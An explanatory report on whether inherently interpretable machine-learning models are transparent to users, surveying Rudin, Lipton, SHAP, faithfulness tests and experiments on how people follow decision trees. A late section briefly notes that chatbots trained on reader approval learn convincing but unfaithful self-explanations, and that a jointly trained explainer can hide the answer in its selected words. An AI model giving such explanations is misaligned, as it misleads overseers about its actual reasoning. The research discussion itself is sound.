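# Whether inherently interpretable models are transparent to their users

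## What does it mean to call a model inherently interpretable?

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted by a computer to records of past cases, that turns a description of a new case into a prediction. The items in the description are called features. For example, a model that predicts whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again might use age, sex and number of prior offences as features, and its prediction would be "arrest within two years" or "no arrest". A person can read off how the features lead to the prediction in some models, but not in many others. Courts, lenders and hospitals use both kinds, so researchers have looked for ways to show people the grounds for a prediction. One way is to build a model whose own structure serves as the explanation. Such models are called inherently (or intrinsically) interpretable. The alternative is to leave the model as it is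 and use a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a readable model in full, which the CORELS algorithm derived from Florida data. The user tries three rules in order. The model predicts arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compares it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is widely used in American courts and takes in more than 130 factors. The two have similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida.

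A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS is a black box, and Rudin suspects that secrecy is the only reason, since the documentation points to a formula that people could read if the company published it. Outsiders at least know which features go into a complicated public model and can analyse its parts, but they may not even be able to run test cases through a secret one.

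### Explanations from a separate method

Post-hoc explanations are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One common form is the surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box's predictions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of features) to COMPAS scores, found that it gave weight to race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that this doesn't follow, because a surrogate can match a model's outputs without calculating them the same way. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate that uses race can match the scores closely even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

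Another form scores the features of a single prediction without imitating the whole model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features of the case one at a time, measuring how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Each feature's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for that case.

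Lundberg and Lee use a toy model small enough to work by hand. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 3. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected score to 3.5, and revealing the cough then lowers it to 2. The fever contributes +0.5 in this order and −1.5 in the reverse order, which averages to −0.5. The cough also gets −0.5, and the contributions add up to the patient's score, since 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. If the starting point is instead a patient with no symptoms, whose score is 0, the same procedure gives each symptom +1. Both sets of contributions are correct relative to their starting points, but a reader could not learn from either that a fever alone would have produced a 5, which is obvious from the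 rule itself. Lundberg and Lee likewise say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

Rudin argues against relying on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that agreed completely with what the black box computes would be the same model in readable form, which would make the black box unnecessary. Any separate, simpler explanation must therefore differ from the black box somewhere, and the user does not know where. A surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produces its predictions.

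The argument is strongest against surrogates. SHAP scores can be arithmetically exact, as in the fever example, and still omit most of what a user would want to know, which Rudin counts as a separate fault. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) illustrate this fault with an estate agent who says a price is based on the roof and the backyard but won't explain how they affected it. Critics reply that a user may be unable to follow even a perfectly faithful model.

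### A definition that rests on constraints

Rudin argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. On her account, interpretable models are usually constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what people know about the domain. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never fall as the number of missed payments rises, and a physicist might require that the model obey a conservation law. For tables of meaningful features, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few terms, and it is usually justified on the grounds that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Sparsity makes no sense for photographs, because using only a handful of pixels would not make a classifier easier to understand.

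In practice the constraint enters the training procedure. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The three rules above are the solution to a problem of this kind.

This definition describes what the builder did to make the model easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model which satisfies the constraints may not be interpretable enough for practical use, and they expect builders to revise the constraints with domain experts over several rounds. Rudin also places models on a spectrum, from those whose features people can grasp jointly, such as the rule list, to otherwise opaque models with a single light restriction. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "inherently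 interpretable" alone which end is meant.

### Three levels of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He proposed distinguishing kinds of transparency by whether a person understands the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

He called understanding of the whole model "simulatability". A person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the prediction. One example is a points score, a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights. Physicians have drawn up hundreds of them. In an invented score for loans, an applicant gets 2 points for a missed payment in the past year, 1 point for a credit history shorter than two years, and −1 point for five years in the same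 job. The lender predicts default at 2 points or more. An applicant to whom all three apply scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the prediction is default. Without the missed payment, the total would be 0 and the prediction repayment. The applicant can work this out by hand and see what would have changed the prediction.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp. The loan score meets this requirement. Its weight of 2 means that a missed payment counts twice as much as a short history. If the lender replaced the three features with the outputs of some preprocessing software and labelled them A, B and C, the sum would be just as easy to do, but nobody could tell what it meant. Even when the features are named, a reader can mistake a weight for the effect of its feature. Lipton points out that the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu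 risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks (models that pass their inputs through many layers of simple units). A guarantee like this helps a developer who has to retrain the model every month, but not an applicant who receives its decision.

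Lipton warned, based on these distinctions, that no family of models is interpretable as such. A linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a branching sequence of tests that ends in a prediction) can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, one prediction from a linear model with 10,000 features takes 10,000 multiplications, while a network with three inputs and two hidden units needs eight, along with a few additions and a simple transformation at each hidden unit. This comparison supports his point only for simulatability, because each of the linear model's weights may still belong to a named feature, while the network's hidden units may not represent anything that anyone can name.

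A decision tree's size can grow much faster than the work of a single prediction. If every path through a tree has ten yes-or-no tests, the tree has 1,024 endpoints, but any one case meets only ten tests. A person might easily follow one path without understanding the whole tree. How large a tree people can follow is an empirical question. Rudin treats this difference between the whole model and a single prediction as an advantage. She describes a loan model made up of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least 4 bad past trades". The full model would fill pages, but the lender would only need to show a rejected client the one ground that applied.

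### Faithful, comprehensible, useful

The word "interpretable" has several meanings, so this report uses a separate term for each. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. A model is transparent if its parts and its calculation are open to inspection. It is comprehensible to a given person if that person understands it well enough for a given task. A decision tree with a thousand leaves on a public website is transparent and is a faithful explanation of its own predictions, but most people will not comprehend it. There are therefore three separate questions: whether the explanation is faithful, whether a given person can follow it, and whether following it improves what that person does.

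A rule list is automatically faithful as an explanation of itself, but a neural network's built-in explanation is not automatically faithful to the network. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the label "inherently interpretable" once applied mostly to simple models, such as linear and additive ones, but researchers now apply it to language models as well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example was attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later tests cast doubt on that. On this view, people were misled because an explanation can be plausible to its readers without being true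 of the model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the most demanding recent definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper on their own company's 8-billion-parameter model. The parts that an explanation refers to must belong to the model's computation, and the explanation must predict how the output changes when someone alters one of them. Separately, each part's label must accurately describe what the part encodes, and the labelled parts must account for a set share of the prediction. If a part labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the label can mislead even when the part's numerical contribution is exactly right. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, so their definition covers models far more complex than a short list of rules.

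Whether a person can follow the explanation depends on the person as much as on the model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the inputs into familiar terms and reasoning from there, arrives at the same result as the model. Under this definition, the same model can be interpretable to one user and opaque to another. Interpretability also comes in degrees, since the user and the model may agree on some inputs and disagree on others. No test of understanding can cover every input, because even a grid of a hundred black-or-white pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰. An experimenter can try a few dozen, and a participant who gets them all right may still be wrong about the rest.

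Finally, better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful or that users understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. They would do better at their task, although the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached its answers. A person may also understand a model perfectly and go on deciding as before. Acceptance of the model is the wrong measure of success too, since Rudin and colleagues hold that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. Rudin gives an example where seeing the calculation should help. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could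 see this would know to allow for it.

### Interpretable to whom

Several researchers have concluded that asking whether a model is interpretable makes little sense without specifying to whom, and *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by their roles. A developer looks for faults and wants to see the whole model and the training procedure. A domain expert, such as a physician, checks whether the features and weights make sense; Rudin and colleagues like to offer such experts many interpretable models to choose from. A decision-maker, such as a judge or a loan officer, considers one case at a time and often knows facts about it that the model lacks. An auditor looks for patterns across many cases, such as whether race makes a difference. A person who has been refused something wants to know why and what would change the decision.

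Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found a similar division in industry between people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use the results. What counted as interpretable depended on a person's role and on negotiation among colleagues. But roles are only a rough guide to needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) notes that one person may hold several roles, and that an auditor may want the same detail about single predictions as a developer but lack the developer's training in machine learning. Experimenters who recruit computer-science students therefore cannot assume that judges would do as well with the same three rules.

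## Is the choice between interpretable models and explained black boxes a false dichotomy?

A false dichotomy is a choice between two options that are not exclusive, or not the only ones. Rudin and colleagues apply the phrase to accuracy and interpretability, because they deny that builders must generally give up one to get the other. Critics apply it to the choice between an interpretable model and an explained black box, meaning a black box used with post-hoc explanations. They say that these two options overlap and that others exist. Both could be right, since a bank might lose no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model and still find that its customers need a separate program to understand the model.

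### Accuracy against understanding

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes did no better on these data than interpretable models, and an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, won one of the prizes. She had seen something similar when her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of records. But the power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

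*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why an accurate model may also be one that people can read. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that noise causes this effect. When outcomes are partly random, a very detailed model fits the noise and does worse on new cases, so the builder chooses a simpler family of models, many of which perform about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of good models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

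Noise can hide differences in accuracy between models. If a model is right in 70% of cases, its measured accuracy typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points across test samples of 1,000 cases, so another model's one-point lead may be due to chance. If it is right in 99% of cases, the variation is about 0.3 points, and a one-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

As Rudin herself says, the theory therefore applies only when outcomes are noisy and a simple family of models can approximate the complicated ones. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to make models perform equally well, and she grants that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) object that basic interpretable models such as decision trees are not competitive, and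 that most companies lack the expertise to build better interpretable ones and so use ready-made networks such as pretrained language models. This fairly describes work with text, but it doesn't refute Rudin's results on tables of loans or arrests.

Even where Rudin is right, she has shown only that an accurate, simple model is likely to exist. By "simple" she means small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. That doesn't mean a given reader would understand it, which is where most of the criticism starts.

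### Who has to understand the model

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, start from Rudin's definition of a black box as a model that is too complicated to understand. Somebody must judge how complicated a model is, and people will judge differently, so Sokol and Vogt conclude that interpretability comes in degrees and varies with the audience. A builder who constrains a model to suit engineers and physicians may produce something that patients cannot follow. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people looked at a picture of a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. People tended to name the feature at the top, which is not always correct.

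An invented tree for loan applications shows how this goes wrong. It first checks whether the applicant's credit history is shorter than two years.

- If the history is short and the applicant owes more than $20,000, the lender refuses the loan.
- In every other case the tree checks for a missed payment. The lender refuses if there is one and lends if there is none.

Credit history is at the top, but changing it alters the decision in only one of the four combinations of the other two features, when the applicant owes more than $20,000 and has never missed a payment. Changing whether the applicant has missed a payment alters the decision in three of the four combinations of credit history and debt. Someone who names credit history as the most important feature has therefore misunderstood the model, even though they can inspect all of it.

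This criticism concerns comprehensibility and doesn't challenge the tree's faithfulness. Rudin can accept most of it, since she already treats interpretability as domain-specific and as a spectrum, and Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose whole calculation people can understand from those they can understand only in part. Differences of degree can also be very large, and almost any reader will understand more from three rules than from a million network weights. The dependence on an audience therefore narrows Rudin's thesis but doesn't defeat it. She can still recommend interpretable models, but she has to say who is supposed to understand them.

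It is a bigger problem for Rudin's policy proposals. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would then have to decide which models count as interpretable, and to whom. A limit on length would be easy to enforce, but it would allow a one-page model that no defendant understands. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This is safer in this respect because a doubtful classification would lead only to a misleading report, not a ban.

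### When the model is too large to read

Sokol and Vogt point out that when a decision tree is too large for anyone to follow, a program can extract short rules from it to make it understandable. They hold that understanding comes from reasoning about what a transparent model shows, and that either a person or an algorithm can do this reasoning. But if an algorithm does it, the user is reading the output of a second program, which was supposed to be what distinguishes explained black boxes from interpretable models.

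The 2023 paper *No silver bullet* argues that even the simplest models need explaining. Suppose an applicant to the lender above has a short credit history, debts of $5,000 and a missed payment. The path to refusal includes all three facts, although the missed payment alone would have been enough. A reader might think that the short history, or even the low debt, counted against the applicant. The paper cites a proof that in some trees, the path for at least one case uses every feature even though a single feature would guarantee the prediction. It adds that only a very restricted class of functions can be drawn as trees without such redundancy.

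Rudin could reply that many trees are larger than they need to be. Older algorithms choose their tests one at a time and may produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, while newer ones search for the best small tree. Here the lender could first refuse anyone with a missed payment, then refuse anyone else who has a short history and owes more than $20,000, and lend to everybody else. This tree makes the same decisions with four endpoints instead of five, and the applicant with the missed payment now gets a one-step explanation. However, better training does not always remove all the redundancy. An applicant refused for a short history and large debts still has a path that begins with "no missed payment", which was not a reason for refusal.

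Rudin's other answer is her loan model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough to explain a refusal. An approval may have no short explanation, because the applicant has avoided every one of those grounds. Rudin sets this case aside by assuming that lenders need to justify only refusals. But even for a refusal, a faithful explanation that gives one ground may not tell the applicant enough to act on. Someone who meets three of the grounds and hears about one may fix that one, apply again and be refused for another.

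Picking out the relevant ground is a kind of processing, so Rudin concedes in her answer that large interpretable models need some processing. She can still say that the program doing it works from the model's real conditions. The need for processing shows that interpretable models sometimes require further explanation, but it gives no reason to prefer a black box.

### Explanations computed from the model's own structure

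Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly describes them as approximations of a system's outputs, made by a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model".

Sokol and Vogt give a counterexample. Each endpoint, or leaf, of a decision tree covers the cases that satisfy all the conditions on the way to it. If two neighbouring leaves make different predictions, crossing the boundary between them changes the decision. A program can read this boundary from the tree and turn it into a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the case would have changed the outcome. For example, the original loan tree refuses an applicant with a short history, debts of $26,000 and no missed payment. The neighbouring leaf grants the loan and differs only in covering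 debts of $20,000 or less, so the program can report that the applicant would have got the loan with debts of $20,000. This explanation is post-hoc, because a separate algorithm produced it after training, but it is exactly true of the model.

Sokol and Vogt consider where an explanation gets its information more important than when it is computed. They call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from a transparent model and uses the same features, and exogenous if it comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or describes the data in different terms. Only endogenous explanations are certain to be truthful, and people can abuse exogenous ones. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites researchers who hid a black box's unfair decisions by approximating it with a model that looked fair and taking the explanations from that model.

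The tree example alone does little to show that black boxes can be explained truthfully, because the program has to read a transparent model. But Sokol and Vogt also say that counterfactuals found merely by trying out inputs are truthful about a model's behaviour, and this method works on black boxes. A program that lowered the applicant's debt in steps of $5,000 would get a refusal at $21,000 and an approval at $16,000. It could truthfully report that $16,000 would have been low enough, though that is $4,000 lower than necessary. So an explanation of a black box need not be wrong. Rudin concludes otherwise because she defines an explanation as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, whereas a counterfactual makes one claim about one case.

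The better objection is that a statement about a black box may be true but uninformative. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which marks the parts of a photograph that a network used as evidence. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, but neither shows how the network used them.

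She also doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions. A lender might tell a refused applicant to reduce debt by $5,000 and increase savings by half, even though the applicant would find it easier to get a job paying $500 more a week. The best advice depends on how hard each change would be for the applicant, which the lender seldom knows and which may change over time. This objection applies equally to a counterfactual from a transparent tree, but the owner can publish the tree so that applicants can look for the easiest option themselves.

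Madsen and colleagues, who define interpretability for their own language model, put the case against post-hoc methods more cautiously in 2026. They accept that these methods can succeed in principle, but object that standard practice doesn't guarantee it, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does not tie them to parts that people can name. They add that the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models have different reasons for their predictions, can make even a faithful post-hoc explanation arbitrary. The effect is also a problem for interpretable models, since a small change in the data may produce a different, equally accurate tree with different reasons. Rudin regards this as an advantage because experts can choose the tree they find most sensible, but she warns that the features in such a model do not necessarily cause the outcome.

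The lack of a guarantee that post-hoc explanations are faithful supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models better than the claim that such explanations must be wrong. Some post-hoc explanations are faithful, so that claim is false, and we can't judge an explanation by when it was computed. But the strongest examples of faithful post-hoc explanations depend on access to a model that is already transparent.

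### A claim that needs checking

Jacovi and Goldberg challenge the other half of Rudin's contrast, the claim that an inherently interpretable model explains itself faithfully. They want researchers to test built-in explanations the same way as post-hoc ones. They also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so their opinions measure only how plausible it is.

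They found that the existing tests depend on three assumptions:

- Two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains them differently is then unfaithful.
- A model reasons alike about similar inputs on which it makes similar decisions, so its explanations for them should also be similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should then change the prediction, and deleting the unimportant ones should not.

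These tests can give the wrong result for simple models. The two loan trees above make identical decisions, but the reasons for some applicants differ between them. If we assume that equal predictions mean equal reasoning, explaining a tree by its path counts as unfaithful, even though each path is exactly what its tree computes. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of the assumptions open. An auditor can check a tree or a rule list more directly by working through the published rules for a few hundred cases and comparing the results with the organisation's actual decisions.

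Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and there will be inputs on which the two diverge. They recommend asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs. The argument applies to most neural networks with built-in explanations, but not to a rule list, which is its own explanation.

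In neural networks designed to be interpretable, often only one part is readable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of modular networks, which answer a question about a passage by assembling a short chain of operations, such as finding the relevant numbers, filtering them and picking the largest. Anyone can read the chain, but each operation is a small black box, and there is little guarantee that the one named "filter" filters anything. Prototype networks classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of stored examples. Rudin says these comparisons are the model's actual computations, but they come at the end of an otherwise ordinary network, so her claim leaves open what the earlier layers have done to the image.

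The 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* counts a method as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. It also includes hybrid models in which some information bypasses the readable parts through a side channel, though it acknowledges that these blur the distinction. A network could therefore qualify even if much of its answer came through the side channel. Requiring verification barely weakens Rudin's thesis for short rule lists, which anyone can check, but it defeats any argument about neural networks that relies only on the label "intrinsically interpretable".

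### Options outside the two camps

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that neither approach has been fruitful. They point to unsupported claims for interpretable networks and to a cycle in which researchers propose post-hoc methods and others debunk them. One of their examples is probing, in which researchers looked for grammatical properties in the internal states of language networks and took the correlations they found as evidence of what the networks had learned. Others then found correlations just as high in untrained networks.

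One of three newer approaches keeps a separate explanation method but trains the predictive model so that the method's explanations become faithful. For example, an explainer might select a few words from a review, and the model would learn to classify the review from those words alone. This can fail if the explainer and the model are trained together. The explainer could select the first word whenever it classifies a review as positive and the last word whenever it classifies it as negative, and the model would only need to detect which word it had received. The selected words would then encode the answer without explaining it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the two separately.

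Another approach makes faithfulness easy to measure by training the model on incomplete inputs as well as complete ones. A natural test of an explanation is to delete the words it marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. But without this training, the model may change its prediction just because the shortened sentence is unlike anything in its training data. Once the model can handle incomplete inputs, researchers can measure how faithful any proposed explanation is and search for the best one. They have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, without changing the design of the networks. The search takes a lot of computation, though, because there are so many combinations of words to try.

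The third approach is to have a model explain itself, as chatbots do. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no way to make such explanations faithful to how the model works. Trainers reward explanations that human readers approve of, but those readers cannot see how the model works, so the model learns to give convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful.

The paper calls all three approaches "first and foremost, just ideas", but they do show that there are more than the usual two options. The two more promising ones also support Rudin, because both rest on the belief that nobody can expect to explain a model that was not built to be explained. The paper says the measurable models reformulate the interpretable camp's programme, from "inherently explainable" to "inherently measurable". They count mainly against ordinary black boxes with explanations added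 afterwards, and only secondarily against interpretable models.

Recent authors who keep the distinction between interpretable models and explained black boxes also allow for approaches between the two. Garouani (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, restates Rudin's "chasm" between explaining black boxes and using interpretable models, but suggests that hybrid models could replace black boxes. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats the design of a model and its later analysis as two routes to interpretability. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, give a practical reason to combine the two: post-hoc methods often work on interpretable models too, and agreement between the two kinds of explanation can support both.

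### What teaching and access can put right

The defence of interpretable models does not depend on every user understanding them immediately, because a person who misreads a faithful model can learn to read it. An instructor could correct the mistake about the loan tree in a few minutes by changing the credit history of several applicants and showing that the decision usually stays the same. A similar lesson would not have helped readers of ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS, because they could read the surrogate's weight on race correctly and still not know whether COMPAS used race. When someone draws a false conclusion from a surrogate, it may be unclear whether the reader or the explanation is at fault.

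This is a real advantage, but faithful explanations in general share it, including a counterfactual taken from a tree. Teaching also takes time. Sokol and Vogt mention that people learn to group items into larger units when they see them repeatedly. A loan officer who uses the same score every day has that opportunity, unlike an applicant who sees it once.

For some purposes, access to a model and its inputs matters more than understanding how the model works. Rudin, for example, is concerned about typing errors in COMPAS. If clerks mistype 1% of its 130-odd entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their forms. With the three entries that the CORELS rule list requires, about 3% will. A defendant who can see the entries can correct them without understanding how the model combines them. An auditor who can run a model can likewise change one feature in thousands of cases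 and count how many decisions change. Both checks would also work on a published neural network, so they are an argument against secrecy more than against complexity. But secrecy gives a model's owner a reason to make it complicated, since, as Rudin observes, outsiders could easily reconstruct a very simple secret model.

Explained black boxes can be useful for finding faults too. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this. Even an incomplete explanation can reveal that a network is using the label.

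The two sides are closer on when to use each kind of model than their slogans suggest. Rudin and colleagues do not ask for interpretability where little is at stake or where people can check and correct the result, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that interpretable models may be preferable for critical applications, and post-hoc explanations for work such as drug discovery, where laboratory experiments will test what the explanations suggest. Despite their criticism, Sokol and Vogt still consider models built to domain-specific constraints the best suited to fields such as healthcare, but they caution that such a model may fail the people it is meant for unless its builders also plan how each audience will understand it.

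## When does a decision tree become too large to follow?

Leo Breiman, who helped invent the standard method of training decision trees, gave them an A+ for interpretability. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote and dispute this grade in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. A tree can have too many branches for anyone to follow. Even a small tree can mislead, because the path to a prediction may include conditions that did not affect it.

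### One path and the whole tree

A case starts at the root, the tree's first test, and follows the branch matching each test's outcome until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. If every test has two outcomes and no path has more than d tests, the tree has at most 2^d leaves. Each extra level can therefore double the number of leaves, but it adds at most one test to the path of any single case.

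Trained trees are usually lopsided, so depth alone is a poor measure of size. A tree of depth ten may have 1,024 leaves, or only 11 if it is a single chain of tests. One of the deepest trees in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) was trained on records of fatal road accidents and has 60 levels and 9,969 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. A reader could still work out any one prediction in at most 60 steps, but would have to compare thousands of leaves to learn what the model does in general.

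Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, find it hard to imagine that anyone would understand a tree with 5,000 nodes as well as one with five. But they don't think it's obvious whether builders should first reduce the number of nodes or the average path length. The answer probably depends on the reader. An applicant who was refused a loan only has to read one path, so its length matters most, but an auditor who wants to know what kinds of people the lender refuses has to look at all the leaves.

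### How well people follow small models

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can work out single predictions. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had really tried. Each participant got a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability.

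Participants first worked out each model's prediction for a given input, an ability Lipton called simulatability. The experimenters then changed one feature slightly and asked what the model would predict now. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the prediction half of the time, so guessing would have been right about half the time on either task. The numbers of correct answers, out of 930, were as follows.

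| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The trees did best on every measure. After Slack and colleagues corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran, participants did not reliably do better than guessing with the neural network on the changed input.

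Lucky guesses inflate all these figures. If everyone who couldn't follow a model guessed, and half of them guessed right, then 77% correct answers on the original input would mean that only about 54% of participants had worked out the tree's prediction. The same correction gives 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. This estimate is rough, since some people who understood the task will have made mistakes, but it suggests that a large minority could not follow even a small tree.

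The trees' advantage may come partly from how the experimenters presented the models. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and only had to compare numbers. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions, then typed a formula with an exponent into a search engine. The neural network required one such worksheet per layer. Slack and colleagues did not include a points score with a few whole-number weights, which is also a linear model and which people might have found much easier.

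They also measured effort in a way that applies to any model, by counting the elementary operations a computer performs for one input. In a tree, each test takes three operations and the leaf takes two, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2. In their example, one input reaches a leaf after five tests, or 17 operations, while another input to the same tree needs ten tests, or 32 operations. The same model can therefore take about twice as much work for one person's case as for another's. Participants took longer as the count rose, whichever model they had. Their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the counts for the other models covered a narrower range.

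Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, some of which took more than half an hour to work through. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but they had no trees or logistic regressions of that size for comparison. In a tree, 100 operations correspond to a path of about 33 tests. A tree that deep could have 34 leaves or several billion with the same operation count, because the count covers the work on one case and does not measure how hard the whole tree is to understand.

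The example tree needs up to ten tests although it uses only two features. Trees often grow this way because each test compares one feature with a fixed number. If a lender approves every applicant whose savings exceed their debts, one subtraction is enough to decide each case. A tree instead has to test savings and debts separately against fixed amounts, such as $10,000, in ever smaller steps, and it will still misclassify some applicants whose savings and debts are nearly equal. A test that compared savings with debts directly would make the tree much smaller. Each test would be harder to read, however, and Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found a preference for trees that test one feature at a time.

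Slack and colleagues used artificial data with features called a, b and c, so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how well a loan officer would follow a tree about debts and missed payments. The officer might remember the conditions more easily, or might answer from experience without checking the tree. The tasks also cover only one case at a time. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and show how a small change in the facts would affect it. They regard being able to work through a model in this way as the minimum for calling it interpretable, but people who can do so may still not know what the model does in general.

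### Longer rules take more time

Lage and colleagues studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The reader finds the rule that fits the case and takes the answer from it. The rules recommended food or medicines to aliens, again so that participants could not rely on outside knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied the amount of text, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one that the system had made, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

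In their summary of these experiments with 900 people, Slack and colleagues report that more complex rules took longer to use but had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports the same pattern for response times, and adds that extra lines also slowed people considerably.

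This doesn't necessarily conflict with the falling accuracy on trees. Extra rules in a decision set mostly lengthen the search, and once readers have found the right rule they can ignore the others. In a tree, each test on the path is another chance to go wrong. A person who gets each test right 98% of the time will reach the correct leaf in about 90% of cases after five tests, but only about 82% after ten. A participant who is willing to search longer can also make up for a long list of rules, but a judge with forty hearings in a day may not have the time.

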